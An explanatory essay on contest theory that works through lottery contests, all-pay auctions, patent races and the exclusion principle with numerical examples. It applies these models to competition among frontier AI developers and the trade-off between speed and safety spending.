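# How the number of contestants, entry and exclusion affect effort in a race

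## What a contest is and how effort in it is measured

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which no participant gets its effort back, whether it wins or loses. Lawsuits, election campaigns, wars and promotion races inside a company are all examples, and so is research when several firms pursue the same breakthrough. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* treats them all as one type of competition. The theory began with Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger's work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to obtain privileges such as a monopoly right. In the past decade economists have begun to apply it to the companies that develop AI.

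One of its standing questions is what happens when the number of contestants changes. Suppose three companies are racing to build the most capable AI and a well-funded fourth joins them. The first three may try harder, since they have one more rival to beat. They may ease off, since each has a smaller chance of winning and effort is expensive. Or they may carry on as before, because the newcomer is too far behind to matter. Total spending can rise even if each of the first three cuts back, because the newcomer adds its own.

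### The parts of a contest

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, defines a contest by its contestants, the action each takes before anyone receives the prize, the cost of that action, the prize, and a rule that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning. The action is usually called "effort", and it covers whatever a contestant spends to win and cannot get back. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, point out that researchers usually measure effort in hours of work for a promotion tournament and in money for a patent race. They add that a sports team's effort on the pitch is itself the product of many inputs, including coaching and management.

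The prize value, V, is what winning is worth to a contestant. When contestants value the same prize differently, v1 is its value to the strongest contestant, v2 is its value to the next strongest, and so on. These values can also represent differences in skill. If effort has a constant cost per unit, a contestant with half that cost behaves in the model like one who values the prize twice as much.

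A contestant who spends x competing for a prize worth V, and wins with probability p, gains pV − x on average. Contestants don't get x back if they lose, whereas losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money.

### From effort to a chance of winning

The most common rule gives contestant i, who spends x_i in a field of n, this chance of winning:

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

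The rule, which comes from Tullock, raises each contestant's effort to the power r, adds up the results, and gives each contestant a chance of winning equal to their own result divided by the sum. If nobody spends anything, each has a 1/n chance. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called r a "mass effect parameter", and Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, wrote of a decisiveness parameter. "Decisiveness" is the clearer name, because r measures how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning.

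At r = 1 the chance of winning equals the contestant's share of total effort. This is the lottery contest, and it works like a raffle in which each unit of effort buys one ticket. As r grows very large, the rule approaches the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays. Take two contestants who spend 60 and 40. In the lottery contest the first wins 60% of the time, and in the all-pay auction it always wins. Other values of r give other chances:

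| Decisiveness (r) | Chance that 60 beats 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 (lottery contest) | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |
| All-pay auction | 100% |

At r = 0, effort does not affect a contestant's chance of winning. Economists sometimes call this case a lottery too, which is confusing because effort matters a great deal in the lottery contest.

Extra effort raises a contestant's chance of winning gradually in a lottery contest, but in an all-pay auction it helps only if it overtakes the rival. Suppose the prize is worth 150 to both contestants, and the first exerts 60 units of effort and the second 40. In the lottery contest, going from 40 to 41 raises the second contestant's chance from 40% to about 40.6%. That gain is worth roughly 0.9, slightly less than the extra unit of effort. In the all-pay auction, any increase up to 59 leaves the second contestant certain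 to lose. Going to 61 takes 21 more units and makes it certain to win, at least until the first contestant responds. Much of the disagreement about how an extra rival affects effort comes from this difference.

Which rule fits a real race depends partly on how much luck affects the result. Suppose each contestant's result is its effort multiplied by a random draw, and the best result wins. Jia and colleagues report that one family of random draws gives exactly the formula above, with a low r when luck matters a lot. This suggests a low r for research that depends on unpredictable breakthroughs, and a high r for a market where every customer moves at once to the best product. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, consider the all-pay auction suitable for research and development contests, but a narrow technical lead does not always capture a whole market.

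Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, places the AI race somewhere in between, because arriving first helps but customers can still switch to a later AI model. In the paper's economic model, a company one year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three are level. Nobody has measured how much a lead improves a company's chance of winning. Gan set this sensitivity so that the companies in the economic model race at a speed assumed beforehand.

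Tullock's formula also assumes that, as long as efforts stay fixed, a newcomer reduces every other contestant's chance of winning by the same proportion, whatever the value of r. When a third contestant who spends 50 joins the pair who spend 60 and 40 in the lottery contest, the first contestant's chance falls from 60% to 40% and the second's from 40% to about 27%, while the newcomer's is 33%. The first is still one and a half times as likely to win as the second.

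Corchón calls this property debatable and gives a counterexample from a sports league. Team 1 earns four points from its two games against team 2, and team 2 earns one. Team 3 loses both its games against team 2 and is equally likely to win both or lose both against team 1. Team 1 therefore wins the league half the time, and team 2 wins it the other half. Without team 3, team 1 would always win. A fourth AI company that targeted one rival's customers would similarly change the odds among the other three.

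A second objection to Tullock's formula is that contestants who spend nothing have no chance of winning if anyone else spends anything. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, since a nation that surrenders does not usually lose everything, and proposed a rule in which the odds depend only on the difference between efforts. Spending of 60 against 40 gives the same odds as 6 against 4 under Tullock's formula, but under Hirshleifer's rule it favors the bigger spender more. Gan applies a difference rule to arrival dates instead of spending, so each month of head start multiplies a company's odds by the same factor.

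### Individual, total and highest effort

Whether more rivals mean more effort depends on whose effort is measured. Individual effort is what one contestant spends, total effort is what all contestants spend together, and highest effort is what the biggest spender spends. These measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, three companies spend 50, 30 and 20, for a total of 100. A fourth enters and spends 25, and the others cut back to 40, 26 and 19. Each of the original three now spends less, and the highest effort has dropped from 50 to 40, but the total has risen to 110.

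The measure of effort that matters depends on who is running the contest. The organiser of a tournament may want high total effort, because every contestant's work is of some use. A buyer who needs one invention wants the best entry and has little use for the runners-up. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate aims and find that the optimal number of contestants differs between them.

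In some contests, an outsider would like everyone to put in less effort. Corchón separates fights that produce nothing of value, such as a struggle over monopoly rights, from contests that yield something useful, such as research. A planner who cares about social welfare would stop many of the fights and might subsidise many of the useful contests. The AI race is hard to classify this way. It produces useful research, but if it also brings a risk of disaster, a society that fears haste may want individual, total and highest effort all to be lower.

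### What effort stands for in an AI race

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and the obvious unit of its effort is computing power. Gan divides each company's computing power into shares for serving customers, for capability research (which trains stronger models) and for safety research. Effort in the race is the share that goes to capability research. At full speed in Gan's scenario, capability research takes half of the computing power, safety research takes 5% and serving customers takes the rest. The same chips can do all three jobs, so a company that loses the race can still use its chips, but it cannot recover the computing time it spent on the race.

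The AI race also fits the definition of a contest only roughly, because a company that comes second may still have a valuable business. Gan allows for this by giving every company a stake that it keeps even if it doesn't win, provided that no catastrophe occurs. In the main scenario, the prize makes up only half of the industry's value.

Speed is another way to measure effort, but a company can cut the computing power it uses for research by a lot and slow down only a little. Gan's race runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that halves its capability share, from 50% to 25%, takes 22.1 months to get there instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the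 pace.

Measuring effort by computing power also leaves out researchers' work. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, use a broader measure, investment in research and development, which can include researchers' pay as well as chips. They model the race as an all-pay contest for a winner-takes-all prize. Rivals may have trouble observing any of these quantities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a delay before a company's internal capabilities become visible to others, so a competitor may be responding to a rival's past effort.

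In some models, effort is the safety work that a team leaves undone. Naudé and Dimitri summarise an early example, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016. Each team has a fixed ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team cannot work harder or hire better people, so it can raise its score only by taking fewer precautions, which makes a disaster that would also affect others more likely.

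In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan keeps the safety share fixed, and firms do more research by serving customers less. "More effort" therefore means less safety work in the first model and fewer services in the second, so a result about the number of firms in one model needs checking before it is applied to the other.

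Even a company that protects its safety budget may give up some safety by going faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, AI systems spend less time at each level of capability, so safety researchers have less time to study them and make less progress before the next level arrives. This assumes that safety research needs calendar time. If faster AI progress sped up safety research just as much, the loss would shrink or disappear.

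None of this makes more effort bad in itself. Wioletta Dziuda, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), grants that competition often helps consumers and encourages innovation. She worries about races in which being first brings enormous rewards, because firms then have a reason to cut corners. Some contestants would apparently like a slower race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

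Which measure of effort matters for safety depends on where the danger comes from. Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster strikes when the most advanced company crosses an unknown threshold, and that a rival close behind adds nothing to the risk, so the relevant measure is the highest effort. Gan assumes that a catastrophe can start at any company, so the effort of the laggards matters too. Under Gan's assumption, a fourth developer that never takes the lead can add to the danger directly, while under Fudenberg and Koh's it affects the danger only if it changes what the leader does.

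Contest theory has four main answers to the question about the fourth company. In a lottery contest between equals, each added rival raises total effort but lowers the effort of each contestant. In an all-pay auction, only the two contestants who value the prize most make any effort, and excluding the stronger of them can raise total effort. An organiser who can choose the field often does best to admit few contestants, and only two if it wants the highest single effort. When taking part is expensive, entry costs keep the field small even if nobody restricts it.

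## The view that more contestants mean more total effort

The lottery contest between equals is the standard case in the economics of rent-seeking. A short calculation shows that, in this contest, total effort rises and individual effort falls as the number of contestants grows.

### Equal contestants

Suppose n contestants all value the prize at V and choose their efforts at the same time. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts at which no contestant could gain by changing its own effort alone. If one contestant spends x and each of the other n − 1 spends y, the first contestant's average gain under Tullock's rule is

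V·x^r / (x^r + (n − 1)·y^r) − x

An extra unit of effort costs 1, so the contestant should keep adding effort until the last unit raises its expected winnings by exactly 1:

V·r·x^(r−1)·(n − 1)·y^r / (x^r + (n − 1)·y^r)² = 1

In a symmetric equilibrium everyone spends the same amount, so y = x. Most of the powers of x then cancel, which leaves r(n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1. Solving for x gives individual effort, and multiplying by n gives the total:

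individual effort = r(n − 1)V/n²

total effort = r(n − 1)V/n

For a lottery contest (r = 1) with a prize worth 100, the results are:

| Contestants (n) | Each spends | Together they spend | Each gains on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When a fourth contestant joins three others, each of the three reduces their effort from 22.2 to about 18.8. The newcomer also contributes about 18.8, which is more than the three reductions combined, so total effort rises from 66.7 to 75. Each later arrival adds less than the one before, because the total can never exceed the value of the prize.

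The raffle comparison helps explain the pattern. If contestants have bought X tickets in all, one more ticket has roughly a 1/X chance of winning, but it also lowers the chance that each of its buyer's other tickets wins. The net gain is therefore V/X times the share of tickets that other people hold. With two contestants that share is a half, so buying more is worthwhile only until the total reaches half of V. With ten contestants, others hold nine tenths of the tickets, and buying more is worthwhile until the total reaches 90% of V. Adding contestants therefore raises the total, but each contestant buys fewer tickets because the total grows proportionally less than the number of contestants.

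When rivals put in more effort, a contestant may respond with more effort or less. With a prize worth 100, the best reply to rivals who spend a total of Y is 10√Y − Y. If they spend 9, the best reply is 21; if they spend 25, it is 25; and if they spend 64, it is 16. Two equal contestants each spend 25, which is the maximum of this formula, so any effort from a third makes both of them spend less. Corchón proves that individual effort falls as the number of equal contestants rises in a wider class of contests, including some in which effort makes the prize itself more valuable.

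### The limit on decisiveness

The formula can hold only when r is at most n/(n − 1). Above that limit, each contestant's average gain, V(n − r(n − 1))/n², is negative, so a contestant would rather spend nothing. The limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten. It is always above 1, so it doesn't affect contests where r is 1 or less.

Cornes and Hartley (2001) show in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* that when r is above 1, at most r/(r − 1) contestants can be active, meaning they spend something. At r = 1.5 and V = 100, two active contestants spend 75 in total and three spend 100, which leaves them with no gain on average. A fourth identical contestant adds nothing to the total, because there is no equilibrium in which all four are active.

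Even the third contestant might stay out. If two are already spending 37.5 each, a third would expect a loss from entering, so a total of 75 is also an equilibrium. The contestant who stays out can even be the strongest. At r = 2, two contestants who value the prize at 100 spend 50 each, and a third who values it at 140 would still lose money on average by competing against them. Above r = 2, there is no equilibrium in which each contestant chooses a single level of effort. The claim that each new rival adds to the total is therefore safest when luck strongly influences who wins.

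### Unequal contestants

Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved the lottery contest for any number of contestants who differ in how much they value the prize or in their ability to win it. The raffle argument works here too. Contestant i gains v_i/X times the share of tickets that others hold, and buys until that equals 1, so its own share of total effort is 1 − X/v_i. The shares of the m active contestants must add up to 1, which gives

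X = (m − 1) / (1/v1 + 1/v2 + … + 1/vm)

A contestant is active only if its v_i exceeds X, because its first ticket costs 1 and brings in v_i/X. One can find the active group by starting with the two highest values, calculating X, and admitting the next contestant if its value is above that total. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) starts from the same equilibrium and notes that at least two contestants are always active.

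Two contestants who each value the prize at 100 spend 50 in total. If a third contestant values it at 60, they join, and the total rises to 2/(1/100 + 1/100 + 1/60), or about 54.5. The newcomer spends only about 5, and each of the original two reduces their spending from 25 to about 24.8. A newcomer who valued the prize at 50 or less would have stayed out, and the total would have remained at 50.

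| Prize values | Individual efforts | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 25, 25 | 50 |
| 100, 100, 60 | 24.8, 24.8, 5.0 | 54.5 |
| 100, 100, 100, 60 | 22.2, 22.2, 22.2, 0 | 66.7 |
| 200, 100 | 44.4, 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 48, 16, 16 | 80 |

A weak contestant can also drop out when a strong one joins. In the third row of the table, another contestant who values the prize at 100 has joined the field of 100, 100 and 60. Total effort is now above 60, so the weakest contestant drops out. Cornes and Hartley give a general version of this result. With values of 100 and 60, the weaker type drops out once there are more than 100/(100 − 60), or 2.5, stronger contestants.

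The last two rows show an exception to the rule that individual effort falls. A favorite who values the prize at 200 faces one rival who values it at 100, then two such rivals. When the second rival enters, the favorite raises its effort from 44.4 to 48, while the first rival lowers its effort from 22.2 to 16. A contestant whose effort exceeds that of all its rivals combined is still on the rising part of its best-reply curve, so it responds to extra competition with more effort. Adding a rival here raises both the highest effort and the total, whereas adding one among equal contestants lowers the highest effort.

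In a lottery contest, an added contestant never reduces total effort. Cornes and Hartley explain this using the share of any given total that each contestant would want to contribute. These shares shrink as the total grows, and in equilibrium they add up to exactly 1. A newcomer who wants a positive share pushes the sum above 1, and only a higher total brings it back down. Removing a contestant, even the strongest, therefore never raises total effort in a lottery contest, although it can in an all-pay auction.

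The result applies to effective effort, but total spending can fall when some contestants produce effort more cheaply than others. Suppose two contestants value the prize at 100 and spend 50 together. A newcomer also values the prize at 100, but can produce each unit of effort at a tenth of their cost. Total effective effort rises from 50 to about 95. The original two cut back to 4.5 each, the newcomer pays 8.6 for its 86 units, and total spending falls from 50 to under 18. A very efficient entrant to an AI race could likewise increase the amount of research while reducing total spending.

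### Patent races

In a race to invent something, speed also matters, and the effect of more firms on each firm's effort depends on when firms pay. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied identical firms that each pay a lump sum at the start. A firm that pays more has a higher success rate, which is its chance per year of making the invention, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. A firm's chance of winning is its success rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates, so the race resembles a lottery contest.

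Call the firm's success rate h, its rivals' combined rate a, the yearly discount rate d and the lump sum x. Its expected profit is

V·h/(a + h + d) − x

In Loury's equilibrium, each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but the invention still arrives sooner on average. The expected wait is 1/(n·h), where n is the number of firms and h is each firm's probability of success per unit of time, and n grows proportionally faster than h shrinks. The result requires a stability condition, under which the other firms cut their investment only slightly when one firm invests more.

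Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation that kept Loury's title, changed how the firms pay. Each pays an entry cost F at the start and then x per year until some firm succeeds, which makes expected profit

(V·h − x)/(a + h + d) − F

Now each firm invests more as rivals are added. An invented example with the same technology in both models shows how large the difference can be. The prize is worth 100, the discount rate is 10% a year, entry is free of charge, and spending x buys a success rate of 0.1√x per year:

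| Firms | Lump sum per firm (Loury) | Expected wait | Yearly spending per firm (Lee and Wilde) | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 1.43 years | 12.9 | 1.39 years |
| 3 | 10.5 | 1.03 years | 16.7 | 0.82 years |
| 4 | 8.9 | 0.84 years | 18.7 | 0.58 years |

The sign of the effect differs because a rival's success ends a firm's payments in only one of the models. When firms pay up front, an added rival shortens the time in which the investment can pay off but doesn't reduce its cost. When firms pay as they go, a shorter race also costs them less.

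Another way to see this is that winning today gives a firm the prize but ends its chance of earning something from the race later. More rivals make that chance worth less, so the firm gains more by winning now instead of carrying on, and each firm spends faster to win.

A firm can spend faster and still spend less over the whole race. In the example, a firm that pays as it goes spends about 18.0 on average with two firms in the race, 13.6 with three and 10.8 with four, because its yearly spending rises but the race ends much earlier. Total spending by all the firms still rises, from 35.9 to 40.9 to 43.3. At least with these numbers, more firms mean higher total spending and an earlier invention in both models.

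They also agree that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for society. A firm that speeds up takes part of its extra chance of winning from its rivals, and it ignores their loss.

Spending on AI computing has features of both models. A company that decides each month how much of its computing power to give to capability research, as in Gan's model, spends as it goes and can stop if a rival wins first, which favors Lee and Wilde's result. A company that has committed to pay for computing whether or not it wins is closer to Loury's case, unless it can use or resell that computing after losing. Data centers therefore count as a lump sum only to the extent that their value depends on winning.

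Lee and Wilde's assumption seems to fit the monthly pace of research better, while Loury's seems to fit commitments that a company can't reverse. Neither fits perfectly, because both models end at the first success, while an AI company may keep spending to catch up after a rival passes a milestone. If it does, the rival's success no longer cuts its costs, and each firm has less reason to speed up.

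### When luck has a heavy tail

The strongest theoretical challenge to this view is Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*. They study equal contestants whose results are the sum of effort and random luck, and the best result wins the whole prize. Individual and total effort can each rise, fall or change direction as the number of contestants grows, depending on how luck is distributed.

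Extra effort changes the outcome only when a contestant is almost level with its best rival. With more rivals, the best rival's luck is usually better, so a close finish requires the contestant to be very lucky too. The effect on individual effort depends on how common such luck is. If luck is uniform, meaning that every value in a range is equally likely, very good luck is as common as middling luck, and individual effort doesn't change with the number of rivals. If better luck is always rarer than worse luck, individual effort falls as the number of rivals grows.

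Total effort depends on the hazard rate of luck, which is the likelihood of a draw at a given level divided by the chance of a draw above it. The rate is high when contestants who beat that level tend to beat it only narrowly. When the cost of effort is quadratic, so that doubling effort quadruples its cost, total effort equals the average hazard rate at the second-best draw in the field. That draw gets better as the field grows, so adding contestants raises total effort if the hazard rate increases with luck and lowers it if the rate decreases.

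With normally distributed luck, the top draws in a large field bunch together, so a little extra effort can decide who wins. When luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme draws are fairly common, the luckiest contestant tends to be far ahead of the runner-up, and extra effort seldom closes the gap. In that case, when another contestant joins, the others cut their effort by more than the newcomer adds.

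Ryvkin and Drugov give an example in which the chance of drawing luck above x is 1/(1 + x), so one draw in ten exceeds 9 and one in a hundred exceeds 99. With k contestants, a prize of 1 and quadratic costs, total effort is 2/(k + 1), which falls from 0.67 with two contestants to 0.5 with three, 0.33 with five and 0.18 with ten. Exponentially distributed luck is the borderline case, where the hazard rate is constant and total effort is the same for any number of contestants.

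For some distributions of luck, total effort starts to decline only in a larger field. The hazard rate of log-normal luck first rises and then falls, so the first few rivals can raise total effort before later ones reduce it. Total effort is also more likely to rise if costs climb more steeply than in the quadratic case, because contestants then cut their effort less when a rival joins.

How far this limits the standard view depends on whether luck adds to effort or multiplies it. Under Tullock's formula, luck multiplies effort and the multiplier has a heavy tail, yet total effort still rises with each added rival, because a contestant who works harder also gains more from a lucky draw. If the multiplier follows the standard heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and each added unit of effort is as hard as the last, Ryvkin and Drugov's results imply that total effort stays constant, and it falls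 only if the tail is even heavier.

Luck in research can either add to effort or multiply it. It adds when a chance discovery helps a small team as much as a large one, and multiplies when a discovery becomes more valuable with the computing power behind it. Ryvkin and Drugov cite evidence that the value and financial returns of inventions have heavy tails, but that evidence alone can't establish which kind of luck produced them.

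A larger field can also produce a better winning result even if everyone tries less, because each added contestant brings another draw of luck. This applies when luck improves the product itself, as a good idea does, and isn't just an error in judging it. In Ryvkin and Drugov's example, which uses the luck distribution behind Tullock's formula, the expected best result gets worse over some range as contestants join, then improves as the extra draws outweigh the lost effort.

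There was almost no direct evidence on this when they wrote. They knew of one experiment, by List and colleagues, that varied both the number of contestants and the distribution of luck. Individual effort followed the predicted patterns, and total effort rose with the number of contestants under all three distributions tested. All three had light tails, so the experiment supports the standard view in the case where the theory predicts it holds, but it did not test heavy-tailed distributions.

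## The view that only the two strongest matter, and that removing the strongest can raise spending

In a lottery contest, even a small effort brings some chance of winning, so a weak contestant may still compete. In an all-pay auction, a small effort can win only if everyone else's is smaller. When contestants in such an auction value the prize differently, only the two who value it most make any effort, and excluding the stronger of the two can raise total effort.

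### Why only two compete

Suppose three contestants value the prize at 100, 40 and 38, and each knows the others' values. They cannot all settle on fixed efforts. If the strongest spent 20, the second would spend 21 and win. The strongest would then spend 22, and the two would keep overtaking each other until they reached 40, where the second would give up because winning would require spending as much as the prize is worth to it. The strongest would then have no reason to keep spending 40, so it would cut back and the second would return.

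The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies: contestants choose their effort at random, with probabilities such that no one can do better by changing their own strategy. The randomness represents rivals' uncertainty about exactly how much a company will spend on research, and doesn't mean that the company literally picks its budget at random.

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied this contest as a model of lobbying, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, later worked out all of its equilibria. When v1 > v2 > v3, there is only one equilibrium. The strongest contestant spends a random amount between 0 and v2, with every amount equally likely. The second spends nothing with probability (v1 − v2)/v1, which is 60% in the example, and otherwise also spends a random amount between 0 and v2. Everyone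 else spends nothing.

To check this, suppose the second contestant spends x. The strongest has spent less than x with probability x/v2, so the second gains v2·(x/v2) − x on average. This is zero for every x up to v2, so the second is willing to choose at random. If the strongest spends x, it wins with probability (v1 − v2 + x)/v1, and its average gain is v1 − v2, or 60 in the example, again for every x up to v2.

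The third contestant would have to beat both of them. If it spends x, its average gain is

v3·(x/v2)·(v1 − v2 + x)/v1 − x

This is negative for any x between 0 and v2. The first part, v3·(x/v2), is smaller than x because v3 is smaller than v2, and multiplying it by a probability can't make it larger. For instance, spending 20 gives the third contestant a 50% chance of beating the strongest and an 80% chance of beating the second, so it beats both 40% of the time. Since it values the prize at 38, that chance is worth 15.2, which is 4.8 less than it spends. Spending 40 would guarantee a win, but the prize is worth only 38 to it.

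The strongest contestant spends just enough that a rival who values the prize at 40 breaks even, so anyone who values it less would lose money by competing. Hillman and Riley used this to explain why few groups lobby over a given political favor, and why they spend little compared with what the favor is worth.

An exact tie for second place is an exception. Baye and colleagues show that there are then infinitely many equilibria, including some in which all three contestants compete. With values of 100, 40 and 40, total effort is 28 if one of the weaker two always stays out, and about 27 if both use the same strategy. A second challenger as strong as the first therefore doesn't raise total effort and may slightly reduce it.

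When two or more contestants are tied as the strongest, total effort equals the full value of the prize on average, however many there are. Two contestants who each value the prize at 100 spend an average of 100 in total, and so do ten. In the lottery contest, two would spend 50 in total and ten would spend 90.

### How much the two of them spend

The strongest contestant spends v2/2 on average. The second takes part with probability v2/v1, and when it does, it also spends v2/2 on average. Adding the two gives

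total effort = v2/2 + (v2/v1)·(v2/2) = (1 + v2/v1)·v2/2

With values of 100 and 40, the strongest spends 20 on average and the second spends 8, for a total of 28.

A stronger favorite lowers total effort, because v1 appears only in the denominator. If the favorite valued the prize at 200 instead of 100, it would still spend 20 on average, but the second contestant would stay out 80% of the time and total effort would fall to 24. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, explains why. If the second contestant did not react, the favorite would want to spend v2 every time and win for certain, and the second would then have no reason to spend anything. Equilibrium returns only when the second contestant makes low efforts more often. The favorite's own spending stays the same, because it depends only on what keeps the second contestant breaking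 even.

### The exclusion principle

An organiser who wants high total effort may therefore do better without the favorite. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries made this argument about politicians who profit from lobbying, according to *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994). A politician might exclude the lobbyist who wants the favor most so that the others compete harder.

In the example, barring the strongest leaves two contestants who value the prize at 40 and 38. The third contestant, who previously spent nothing, now stays out only 5% of the time. Total effort rises from 28 to (1 + 38/40)·38/2, or about 37. The average highest effort also rises, from 22.7 to 25.0, so an organiser who cared only about the best entry would gain too.

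Barring the strongest raises total effort whenever

(1 + v2/v1)·v2/2 < (1 + v3/v2)·v3/2

Excluding the favorite can raise total effort even when the favorite is not far ahead. If the other two contestants value the prize at 40 and 38, exclusion does so once the favorite's value exceeds about 47. The gap between the second and third contestants matters more. If the favorite's value is 100 and the second contestant's is 40, exclusion raises total effort only if the third's is more than about 31. If the third's value is less than about 62% of the second's, exclusion never raises total effort, no matter how high the favorite's value is. This is because total effort with the favorite always exceeds half the second contestant's value, and the remaining two would exert less than that.

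The principle also depends on the favorite behaving exactly as the equilibrium requires, but the favorite has little reason to do so, because it gains 60 on average whether it spends 5, 20 or 40. If it spent 40 every time to be sure of winning, total effort would be at least 40, more than the 37 that exclusion produces. In a laboratory test, Fehr and Schmid (2017), *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*, found that exclusion did not raise total effort, mainly because the strongest contestants often spent at least as much as the prize was worth to their closest rival.

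The case for removing the strongest contestant is also weaker when second place is valuable. *Contests for Priority Access* (Platt, 2011) studies customers who pay for their place in a queue to buy a scarce good. The second in line can buy whatever the first leaves. In an example with three customers, barring one raises the seller's revenue only if second place is worth relatively little, and the best customer to bar may be the weakest. A race between AI companies probably resembles this queue more than a contest in which the loser gets nothing.

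### Handicaps and minimum bids

An organiser who can change the rules has better options than exclusion. Gale and Stegeman propose a handicap under which the strongest contestant wins only if it outspends every rival by a set margin, and otherwise the prize goes to the rival that spent the most. If the two strongest contestants value the prize at 100 and 40, the organiser can set the margin just below 60. The strongest then adds that margin to what it would otherwise have spent, so its effort lies between about 60 and 100. The second contestant's spending and each contestant's chance of winning stay the same.

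Total effort rises from 28 to almost 88, compared with 37 from exclusion. Under the ordinary rules, the favorite can expect to gain 60 because it never has to spend more than 40 to win. The handicap makes it spend nearly all of that gain. Kirkegaard shows that the favorite would pay an entry fee of just under 60 and then behave as before, so charging that fee would bring in the same total.

Under this handicap, the organiser should never bar the strongest contestant, but Gale and Stegeman find that barring contestants in the middle may help. If the organiser bars the contestant who values the prize at 40 and keeps the one who values it at 38, total spending rises from 88 to 88.2. With a rival who places no value on the prize, the favorite alone would spend almost 100. In lobbying, this would look much like a bribe, which is one reason a politician might prefer a less profitable contest with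 more visible rivalry. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* similarly finds that the exclusion principle no longer applies when organisers can favor particular contestants and choose the bias that produces the most total effort.

A reserve price, or minimum bid, can also raise spending. If the minimum in the example contest is 50, the contestants who value the prize at 40 and 38 stay out, and the favorite spends 50. That is more than exclusion produces, and a minimum of 99 would raise spending to 99. Bertoletti (2016), in *Reserve prices in all-pay auctions with complete information*, shows that a version of the exclusion principle still holds with a minimum bid, but fails if the minimum is large enough. Bertoletti (2006), in *On the reserve price in all-pay auctions with complete information*, argued that the principle seems to rely on a "weak" seller, one with little bargaining power.

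These objections are strongest when one party controls both the prize and the rules, as a politician or tournament organiser does. A minimum bid also requires the organiser to withhold the prize if nobody meets it. A government that can block a company from a market but can't decide which product customers choose lacks these powers, so the exclusion principle may still describe what happens when it blocks the leader.

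### Why the lottery contest gives the opposite result

In a lottery contest, by contrast, the same three contestants all take part, and barring the strongest reduces total effort from about 32.6 to 19.5.

| Average effort by contestant value | 100 | 40 | 38 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, all three admitted | 20 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| All-pay auction, strongest barred | – | 19 | 18.1 | 37.1 |
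| Lottery contest, all three admitted | 22.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 32.6 |
| Lottery contest, strongest barred | – | 10.0 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

In both contests, the two weaker contestants try harder once the favorite is gone. In the all-pay auction, their combined effort rises by 29, from 8 to 37, which more than replaces the favorite's 20. In the lottery contest, it rises by only 8.9, from 10.6 to 19.5, which is much less than the favorite's 22.

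The favorite discourages its rivals far more in the all-pay auction than in the lottery contest. A weak contestant in the all-pay auction usually gets nothing for its effort, so it mostly stays out, whereas in the lottery contest any effort has some chance of winning. Two nearly equal contestants also compete harder in the all-pay auction, where a tiny lead wins. Together they spend almost the full value of the prize, versus about half in the lottery contest. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proved that the exclusion principle does not apply to the lottery contest, for any number of contestants with unequal values.

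A limit on spending can also raise total spending in an all-pay auction. Suppose nobody may spend more than 19 in the contest between the contestants who value the prize at 100 and 40. Both then spend 19 and each wins half the time, so the total is 38 instead of 28. The limit stops the favorite from outspending its rival, so the rival no longer has a reason to stay out. Che and Gale discovered this effect, and Fang shows that it does not occur in the lottery contest either.

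The all-pay results can apply even when the biggest spender is not certain to win. In *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, Alcalde and Dahm (2010) studied a broad class of contests in which effort affects the chance of winning less sharply than in the all-pay auction. Kirkegaard reports that, for Tullock's formula with two contestants, their work implies that there is an equilibrium with the same average spending as in the all-pay auction whenever r is at least 2. The exclusion principle can therefore hold at r = 2, where luck still substantially influences who wins.

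But other equilibria may exist at the same r. In the previous section's example with r = 2, the contestant who values the prize at 140 stays out and the two who value it at 100 spend 100 in total, whereas the all-pay formula for values of 140 and 100 gives about 86. Ewerhart's *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* gives conditions under which every equilibrium produces the same total as the all-pay auction. These conditions require the contest to be close to an all-pay auction, so the prediction is more reliable when luck matters little.

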